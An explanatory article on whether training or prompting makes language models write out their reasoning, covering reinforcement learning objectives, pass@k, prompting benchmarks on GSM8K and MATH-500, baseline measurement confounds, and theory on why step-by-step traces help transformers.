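# Training language models to write out their reasoning, compared with prompting for it

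## Two ways to make a model reason in writing

A language model, a program that continues text, can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. The text between the question and the final answer is a reasoning trace; older papers call it a rationale, a scratchpad or a chain of thought. Large models tend to answer multi-step problems more accurately when they write one.

A model can write out its reasoning, called a trace, because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. Eliciting a trace means choosing a prompt or sampling method that makes the model write out steps, without changing the model. Training changes the model so that it writes useful steps without special prompting. The two methods can produce similar outputs, so it is easy to credit one with the other's effect. Training takes much more compute, so it matters how much it adds and how it changes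 the trace.

### Tokens, weights and prompts

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. How text is split into tokens can matter. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their addition problems so that each digit became a separate token. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the procedure always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. The same question can therefore lead to different traces and answers when the model is sampled more than once.

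The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next, across an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Any later training is called post-training, and two kinds matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, but on a smaller set of texts chosen as examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

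A prompt changes the text on which the model's probabilities depend but not the model's weights, so its effect lasts only as long as that text is in the model's context. For example, placing three worked solutions before a question ("few-shot" prompting) makes a fourth worked solution a likely continuation. Training changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every later prompt, including prompts that don't ask for steps.

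In an early experiment, Nye and colleagues asked a model with about 137 billion weights to predict the output of small, artificially generated Python programs. With three examples in the prompt, the model was right on 11% of the test programs when it answered directly and on 26.5% when it first traced the execution line by line. After fine-tuning on 400 such programs, these figures rose to 20% and 41.5%. Traces helped in both settings, and fine-tuning helped more with traces than without.

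The prompted model's 26.5% depends on relaxed scoring. The model kept using the wrong name for the final variable, which put its accuracy at roughly zero under strict scoring, so the researchers loosened the criterion for that one condition. Fine-tuning therefore helped partly by making the format reliable. Training on traces also didn't always improve results. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned on just 374 programming tasks written by people, the model with traces reached 5%, compared with 10% for the model without them.

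### The same problem with and without a trace

The best-known example is in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before this question, the prompt shows a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solution gives only the answer, 11, the model also gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the solution explains that two cans of three balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

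Only the example in the prompt differed. A model trained to reason in writing writes out its reasoning without an example, sometimes where readers might not expect it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, compares how two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek-V3 just writes the poem. DeepSeek-R1, which went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, first writes several paragraphs of planning about bowls, verbs for swimming, themes and rhyme, with markers separating the planning from the poem.

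### Reinforcement learning on text

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to supply the text that the model should imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes. The basic method goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who gave the name REINFORCE to a family of rules that adjust a network's weights along the gradient of expected reward, that is, in the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. For a language model the rule comes down to this:

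$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's sampled response (trace and answer together), and π is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives to that response. The ∇ term is the direction in which to move the weights to make *y* more probable. The factor in front sets how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. In that factor, *R* is the reward that *y* earned, and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt. Responses that earned more than the baseline become more likely, and those that earned less become less likely. Lambert explains that the baseline makes the updates less noisy, and that it leaves their expected direction unchanged as long as it does not depend on the particular response.

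Suppose a model samples four solutions to the apple problem, and only one gives the correct answer, 9. A verifier, here a program that compares each final number with 9, gives that solution a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, gives the right solution a factor of +0.75 and each wrong one a factor of −0.25.

The simplest versions of the method apply that one factor to every token of a solution, so if the right solution contained a false step that didn't spoil the answer, training makes that step more likely too. If all four solutions fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn from a problem only if it already solves it occasionally, although practice on other problems may change its odds of doing so. Much of the later dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds ability starts from this limitation.

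### Measuring what a model can reach: pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt gives the same score, zero, to a model that never solves a problem and to one that solves it once in fifty tries but failed this time. The measure pass@k separates them. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the idea from earlier work on program translation and supplied an estimator that later work still uses. For each problem they drew *n* samples (200 in their case), counted the *c* correct ones, and computed

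$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. The score is the average over problems. Codex, Chen and colleagues' model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Large jumps like this are expected from the arithmetic. On one of the problems they print, a single sample had a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one success in 100 independent samples is about 39%.

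The measure assumes that the samples are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that violate this assumption by counting the test cases of one submission as separate attempts. Scores also depend on temperature. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 at *k* = 1 and 0.8 at *k* = 100, so comparing two models at one fixed temperature can unfairly favour either of them.

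A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which sample is right. A further fine-tuned version of Codex produced a correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked one sample per problem, the one to whose tokens the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. That is better than the 37.7% from a single draw, but still far below 77.5%.

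### What the training optimises

Methods for getting traces differ in many technical details, but the most useful way to order them is by what they optimise.

| What the method optimises | Who writes the trace | What the training signal depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompting) | The model | There is no signal, and the weights stay fixed |
| The likelihood of given traces | People, or another model | Every token of the given text |
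| The likelihood of the right answer after a self-written trace | The model | How probable the right answer is |
| A reward for the answer | The model | Whether the final answer or result is right |
| A reward for the steps | The model | A score for each step |

The order reflects who decides what a trace should look like and is not a ranking by strength. With given traces, the people or the model that wrote them decide. With signals that depend only on the answer, nobody does, and any text that leads to the right result is acceptable. With a reward for the steps, the trace itself is judged again.

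Maximising the likelihood of the right answer is closely related to maximising the reward for it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the relation by treating the trace as a hidden variable. The probability that the model ends with the right answer, *p*, is summed over all the traces that lead there. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 maximises the average of *p* over problems, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining and fine-tuning, maximises the average of log *p*. The gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* multiplied by 1/*p*, so maximum likelihood gives much more weight to difficult problems. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries gets a weight of 100, and a problem that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2.

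The link to pass@k is neat:

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so its objective is accuracy on a single try. It does not directly reward the model for staying able to reach a rare correct answer in a hundred tries.

The same analysis shows that the two objectives are closely related. The gradient of log *p* equals the average, over successful traces only, of the direction that makes each trace more likely. A trainer can therefore approximate it by sampling traces, discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest. In code, the two estimators differ only in whether they divide by the number of all samples or the number of successful ones. Lambert similarly notes that the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its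 own successful traces, effectively approximates the policy gradient, though it filters its samples differently.

### From written solutions to reasoning by default

Training on written reasoning is older than prompting for it. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), a Google team collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions, partly from exam-practice material and partly from crowdworkers. They trained a model to write the solution before choosing an option. Their model doubled the baseline's accuracy on a task where standard models of the time did no better than chance.

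Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human explanations for commonsense questions and fine-tuned a language model to write such explanations. A second model used its output to pick the answer. Test accuracy rose to 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier system. With the human explanations as input instead, accuracy on the development questions was about 90%, but the people who wrote them had seen the right answers, so that figure is weak evidence about reasoning. Nye and colleagues followed with scratchpads in 2021.

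All of this depended on people or hand-written algorithms to supply the steps. Wei and colleagues gave the cost of collecting good rationales as a reason to try prompting instead. In 2022, they showed that a very large model with eight worked examples in its prompt could beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 on a benchmark of word problems. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) raised a more fundamental objection, that human traces offer no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve.

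For the next two years prompting got most of the attention. Work on training continued, including STaR and its successors, but in Lambert's account these methods either did not scale as far as later ones or improved mathematical skill while worsening general performance. The base models may also have been too weak. Lambert cites several sources for the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

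The return to training became public on 12 September 2024 with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm with teaching the model to "think productively using its chain of thought". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick that users had been putting in their prompts since 2022. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out in January 2025, with openly available weights and a published recipe that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Other developers soon followed, and Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

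By late 2026 the leading models reason by default, and users can often choose only how much. Several 2025 models already let users turn thinking on or off or set a level of effort. Default reasoning has made prompting harder to study on its own, because telling a model to think step by step tests very little if it would have done so anyway. A clean comparison requires a base model or a system from 2022.

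## What prompting alone achieves

Many 2022 measurements of prompting use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

### Worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight problems by hand and placed them before every GSM8K question. Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, solved 56.9% of the questions with these examples, compared with 17.9% in a control condition where the examples gave only the answers. On problems that needed a single operation, PaLM already scored 94.1% without the steps, and including them did not improve its score.

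Results also depended on who wrote the steps. Three of the researchers each wrote steps for the same examples and tried them on LaMDA, another Google model. On a task about tracking coin flips, where guessing gives 50%, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two researchers could not write a prompt that worked but a third wrote one that worked perfectly, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

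### A single instruction

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the question and the model's response back with a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 48.7% with eight examples that included worked steps, and 15.6% with eight that gave only answers. OpenAI had already fine-tuned that version to follow instructions, but PaLM, a base model, improved about as much, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

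The researchers also compared 16 wordings of the instruction on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems where the model scored 17.7% without any instruction. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7%, "First," gave 77.3% and "Let's think" gave only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, so adding text was not enough by itself to raise the score much.

The instruction brought no improvement on commonsense questions, though one result shows how much such comparisons can depend on the phrase used to draw out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers were right 12.7% of the time, far below guessing, when the phrase was fitted to the yes-or-no format. With a plain "The answer is", they were right 54.3% of the time. Accuracy with steps was 54.8% and 52.3% respectively, so the instruction raised accuracy by 42 points with the first phrase and lowered it by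 2 with the second.

### Majority voting

A single trace can reach a wrong answer by chance. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 traces for each question and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct solutions may take different routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent. The first two columns come from Wei and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues, whose single-trace scores differed from the earlier ones by up to three percentage points.

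| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps | Steps and a vote over 40 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | – |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | – |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 74.4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7 | 63.1 | 78.0 |

Unlike pass@k, voting selects a single answer without using the correct one. It requires 40 times as much sampling and works only where answers have a fixed form that a program can compare. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for its trace made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM), because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its traces, right or wrong. Later sampling methods are intended to match trained models without changing any weights.

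Fine-tuned GPT-3 reached about 35% after training on the 7,500 problems, and 55% with a second trained model as verifier. The best prompted models scored higher, but they were also larger or newer, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the model.

### Small models, then and now

The top rows of the table show the other well-known finding of 2022, that examples with steps can make small models less accurate. PaLM with 8 billion weights lost accuracy, and so did a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion, which fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues concluded that steps help only models with about 100 billion weights or more, although their own 62-billion-weight model tripled its score on GSM8K. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer.

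*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this size threshold is falling as developers fine-tune models to reason in steps. The best evidence comes from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), which tested 29 open-weight models with at most 35 billion weights. Median accuracy on GSM8K was 27.9% when the prompt asked for the answer alone and 91.9% with "Let's think step by step". The study also examined eight series of models, with the models in each series differing only in size. On each benchmark, the instruction lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series.

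All 29 had gone through post-training. Their large response to a prompt from 2022 therefore reflects their training as well as the prompt.

### What prompts add to trained models

According to Ariel and colleagues, a 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts help models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but have negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models.

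Worked examples can also lower accuracy. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts on three models from 2024: Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model that does well in mathematics; and Llama 3.1, a general model without special tuning for reasoning. The table shows each model's best GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, for each kind of example.

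| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked examples from the training set | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Worked examples that the model wrote itself | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The instruction added about 2 points for the two models that were already good at mathematics and 14 for Llama. Worked examples from the training set lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points compared with the bare question. Qwen2.5's score fell less than the researchers suggest. They report its best score with such examples as 83.4%, but one variant in their own results reached 87.6%.

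They attribute the losses to distraction, saying that human-written examples push a model to copy a style and an answer format that differ from its own. This fits the last row of the table, where using the model's own solutions as examples did little or no harm. Format alone can have a large effect. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the training set's format, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt extracted the answer from the same solutions. These findings come from three mid-sized models on one benchmark, with randomly chosen examples, so larger models or better-chosen examples could give different results.

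### Requesting a direct answer and forcing one

The benefit of written steps is measured as the difference between a model's accuracy with them and its accuracy without them. Accuracy without steps is hard to measure if the model writes them anyway. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found written reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Averaged over five models with thinking fully off, strict answer-only prompts produced a bare answer to about 40% of such questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

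Ariel and colleagues measured how much this behaviour distorts comparisons. They had models answer every question under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer alone. The third, the forced baseline, used the same request, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A model's gain is its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt minus its accuracy in one of the two baselines.

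The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Any built-in reasoning mode was off. Because small changes in wording affect accuracy, the researchers tested every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

When the prompt asked for the answer alone, replies ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. With a stricter request, "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of replies were still that long. A language model judged whether replies contained reasoning, and it agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K and 68% of those on MATH-500. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At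 most 1% of short replies contained a reasoning step.

Long replies were also much more accurate. On MATH-500 they were right 38.0% of the time, while the same models scored 17.7% on the same questions with forced answers and 46.9% with step-by-step prompts. The researchers then reworded the request, which changed how often each model wrote at length. In the models where the share of long replies changed substantially (13 on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), accuracy in the requested baseline rose with that share, while accuracy in the forced baseline stayed flat.

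Simple arithmetic shows what follows for the measured gain. Let *w* be the share of long replies in the requested baseline, *C* the accuracy with steps and *F* the accuracy of forced answers. If long replies score like step-by-step answers and short ones like forced answers, accuracy in the requested baseline is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and the gain over it is

$$C - \big[wC + (1-w)F\big] = (1-w)(C-F)$$

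A model that always reasons when asked not to (*w* = 1) would show no gain at all, however much it depends on reasoning.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba that the researchers tested alongside the 29, comes close to this case. With its reasoning mode off, it was the most accurate of the study's 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. When asked for the answer alone on MATH-500, it wrote long replies to 79% of the questions. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over the requested baseline, so the long replies account for most of the difference between the two gains.

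### What happens to older claims

In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, the model was free to reason in the baseline. Whether the baseline allows reasoning matters most for claims about which models benefit. The researchers checked which model in every pair gained more under each baseline, and the answer changed for about one pair in five. Switching between two prompt templates changed the answer for only 4–8% of pairs.

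The claim that larger models gain more held in seven of the eight series on MATH-500 under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one. Meincke and colleagues also used requested baselines when they found that prompts help most where models do not reason unprompted. Their finding may well correctly describe what the prompt adds, but it does not show that those models gain most from reasoning itself.

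The large gains reported in 2022 are probably more reliable. Wei and colleagues' control prompts used examples that showed only answers, and such examples nearly stop unrequested reasoning even in recent models. On GSM8K, five of these examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. A meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, as summarised in *Opening the Black Box* (2026), found large gains on tasks that need multi-step or symbolic reasoning and often negligible ones on questions of knowledge or common sense. The new data show the same pattern, with symbolic tasks gaining 14.5 points more than language tasks over the requested baseline and 18.2 more over the forced one.

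The forced baseline is also imperfect, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. On MATH-500, one Qwen model wrote hardly any working in either baseline, yet it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its answer. However, some small gains are not artefacts of the baseline. On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from Wikipedia passages it is given, the average gain was 0.9 points over the requested baseline and −1.3 over the forced one, so steps seem to add little there.

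### The effect of the prompt and the effect of reasoning

If a model scores only slightly higher when prompted to reason than when asked to answer directly, the instruction made little difference. This does not show how much the reasoning helped, because the model may have reasoned in both conditions.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems, with its reasoning mode on or off and with or without an instruction to solve the problem step by step. With the mode on, the instruction changed accuracy by between −7.7 and +7.7 points, depending on temperature. That is at most three problems in either direction, with one answer per problem, so it could easily be noise. Turning the mode on made a far larger difference. At temperature zero, it raised accuracy over both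 prompts from 9.0% to 53.8%.

Prompting did not make up for turning reasoning mode off. With the mode off and temperature at zero, the model answered correctly in seven of 78 attempts, half of which used the step-by-step prompt. Even if all seven correct answers came from that half, accuracy with the prompt was only 18%. This may not have been a fair test of the prompt, because the only reply to it that the researchers print gives the final answer before the explanation.

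Results differ on easier problems. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family, on MATH-500. The models averaged 85.5% with their built-in reasoning on, and 90.2% with it off and the 2022 instruction in the prompt. However, a length limit cut off 12.8% of the built-in reasoning traces, and the models that rarely hit the limit did better with built-in reasoning than with the prompt. A short instruction can therefore come close to a trained reasoning mode on such problems, at least in models that have already had that training.

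## Why writing out steps can help

A trace adds no information about the world, because the model produces it from the question and its own weights. So in principle, as Zelikman and colleagues note, traces would not help an optimal language model, meaning one that already assigned the right probability to every text.

Real models fall short of that ideal for at least three reasons. They can do only so much computation before producing the next token, some facts rarely appear together in their training text, and some tasks are very hard to learn from answers alone. Writing out steps can help with all three, but each has different consequences for training.

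### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B. Each layer processes all the tokens of a question in parallel, so a longer question requires more computation but not more sequential steps. This is a problem for tasks such as nested arithmetic, where the outer operations depend on the results of the inner ones. If the model writes down an inner result, that result becomes input for another pass through all the layers. As Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, the effective depth of the computation therefore grows with the length of the written reasoning.

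A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, with a circuit size that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Most researchers believe that many sequential problems, including solving systems of linear equations, lie outside this class.

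In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how long a trace must be to get beyond these limits. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Length of the trace | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| No trace | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
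| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The table's limit for logarithmic traces comes from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, and is slightly tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

To show what long traces make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and how it moved. It has no tape of its own, so it uses this trace as memory. It adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and looks up the symbol it wrote.

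This construction assumes small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The claim that traces add power also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than the classes above it. Researchers widely believe this, but it was still unproved in August 2026.

Feng and colleagues studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, with numbers taken modulo a prime. If a similar conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only polynomially with problem length cannot answer directly once the problems are long enough. A transformer that writes out the solution can solve arithmetic problems of any length with five layers and equations of any length with four. When the researchers trained transformers on these and two other tasks, models that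 answered without steps mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on worked steps learned the tasks and could also solve longer problems than they had seen in training.

The theorems are about which weights exist. Feng and colleagues constructed their weights by hand, and their proof does not show that training would find them. The impossibility results hold for inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish the length at which a particular model starts to fail. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to trained models is a central challenge for the field. Still, if a task needs many dependent steps, training a model of fixed size on direct answers isn't enough. To be reliable at every length, the model has to write traces that grow with the problem.

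### Facts that rarely appear together

Writing out steps can also help a model combine facts that rarely appear together in its training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, illustrate this with the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on such pages can first write that the capital is Paris, which replaces one unfamiliar question with two familiar ones.

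If *A* is the country, *B* the capital and *C* the climate, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

as long as the country tells us nothing more about the climate once we know the capital. The model can learn both factors on the right from its training text, even if it never sees *A* and *C* together. Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version of this for a chain of variables where the training data show only neighbouring pairs. For two variables further apart, the direct estimate is just a uniform guess, while the estimate through the variables in between is a mixture of that guess and the true probability.

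They then trained transformers from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, each with the value 0 or 1. Each training example showed only a cluster of closely linked variables, and some pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, the models' estimates were much more accurate when they first generated values for other variables. The benefit depended on the data:

- When examples showed nearly all the variables at once, steps made little difference.
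- When the clusters didn't match the real links, the models never learned reliable steps to chain together.
- Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help.
- For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in clusters, direct estimates were already almost perfect.

Clustered data also made learning faster. A model trained on all the variables together, including the pairs in question, needed over three times as much training to estimate those pairs directly with the same accuracy.

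*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports a similar pattern in full-sized language models. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models could recall each fact. On questions that combined two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, they generally answered well when they wrote out their reasoning and no better than chance when they didn't, even though their training had included direct answers to such questions about 450 other couples.

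One possible cause is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. To answer directly, a model must look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. The researchers enforced this order in Llama 3 8B by training earlier layers on the marriages and later ones on the birthplaces, but the model still failed to answer directly.

Models did succeed without writing out steps when the two facts had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt, which fits Prystawski and colleagues' account. They could also combine an invented fact, such as a fictional character's favourite programming language, with one from pretraining, such as who created that language. Separation in the training data therefore makes direct answers harder, but not always impossible.

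On this account, training data needs to cover single steps well. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) applies this idea to choosing traces for fine-tuning. Single steps had close matches in the training data (a cosine similarity of 0.935, where 1 is the maximum), while whole traces had weaker ones (0.760), so the method scores traces step by step. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that training on traces with severe gaps between steps reduced accuracy by up to 27.83%.

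### Parity in one jump and in steps

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 contains three ones, so its parity is 1.

A model could be trained to do this from answers alone, using examples such as 10110 with the answer 1 and 11110 with the answer 0. Changing any single bit flips the answer, so knowing four of the five bits doesn't help predict it. A model that has worked out part of the rule does no better than one that guesses, so training has almost no partial progress to build on. A model could memorise all 32 cases with five bits, but with 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵, which is too many to memorise.

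Now keep a running total, writing down the parity of the bits read so far:

| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. A 0 leaves the total unchanged and a 1 flips it. The model has only four cases to learn, and a single long string usually contains all of them.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shallow transformer can compute the parity of a string of any length in one go, by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. The difficulty is finding weights that do this, because training on answers alone would need an unreasonable number of examples.

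Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that without the steps, any training method based on finite-precision gradients needs a large number of updates to teach a one-layer transformer to learn parity. One update is enough if training also scores the intermediate parities and supplies the correct earlier ones at each step. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper limit on a model's error on new strings. The limit grows linearly with string length when the model writes the steps and exponentially when it doesn't. This result assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and little sensitivity to changes in them, and the actual error can be far below the limit.

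### When long demonstrations are rare

Text from the internet may contain many answers but few that show the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues imitated this with parity data in which a share *p* of the examples included the running total and the rest gave only the answer. Transformers trained to predict the next token quickly learned to solve the problem with the running total, but not without it. They wrote out the running total with probability *p* and otherwise guessed, so their sampled answers were right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 62.5% for *p* = 1/4.

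With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the models did no better than chance if *p* was below about 1/3. When *p* = 1/4, for example, a quarter of the weight is on the running total, which always starts with the first bit of the string. Half of the guesses happen to match that bit. Once the model has written it, continuing the running total therefore has a weight of 1/4, and stopping has a weight of 3/8 (half of the remaining 3/4). The model stops and gives the first bit as its answer, which is right for 10110 but wrong for 11110. In general, stopping is more probable when (1 − *p*)/2 is larger than *p*, which means *p* is below 1/3.

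Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. Suppose the trainer uses STaR, keeping only the model's correct answers for fine-tuning. All the long answers survive, but only half of the guesses do, so the share of long answers becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long, correct answer. One round raises the share from 1/4 to 2/5, which is above the threshold, so greedy decoding now writes out the running total and gets every string right. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold takes six rounds.

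In experiments with 50 bits and *p* = 1/4, greedy accuracy stayed around 50% through roughly ten million training sequences. It rose to 100% almost immediately after the switch to reinforcement learning, and the typical response grew from one token to 50. In most set-ups, a reward for the final answer alone was enough. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early, even though responses became longer.

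The responses grew even though parity doesn't need the extra serial computation. Longer responses during reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that a task needs it. Responses may grow only because the model's long ones are right more often than its short ones.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the combined training remains efficient as long as the share of long demonstrations doesn't shrink exponentially with the length of the string. The proof covers a series of simple linear models, with a reward that checks the whole trace. The model also has to learn the long form before reinforcement learning can amplify it. When the researchers trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers with workings in only 10% of examples, none of three runs learned the workings, and reinforcement learning failed too. With five-digit numbers and workings in 25% of examples, the same procedure succeeded,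 although greedy accuracy had been close to zero before reinforcement learning.

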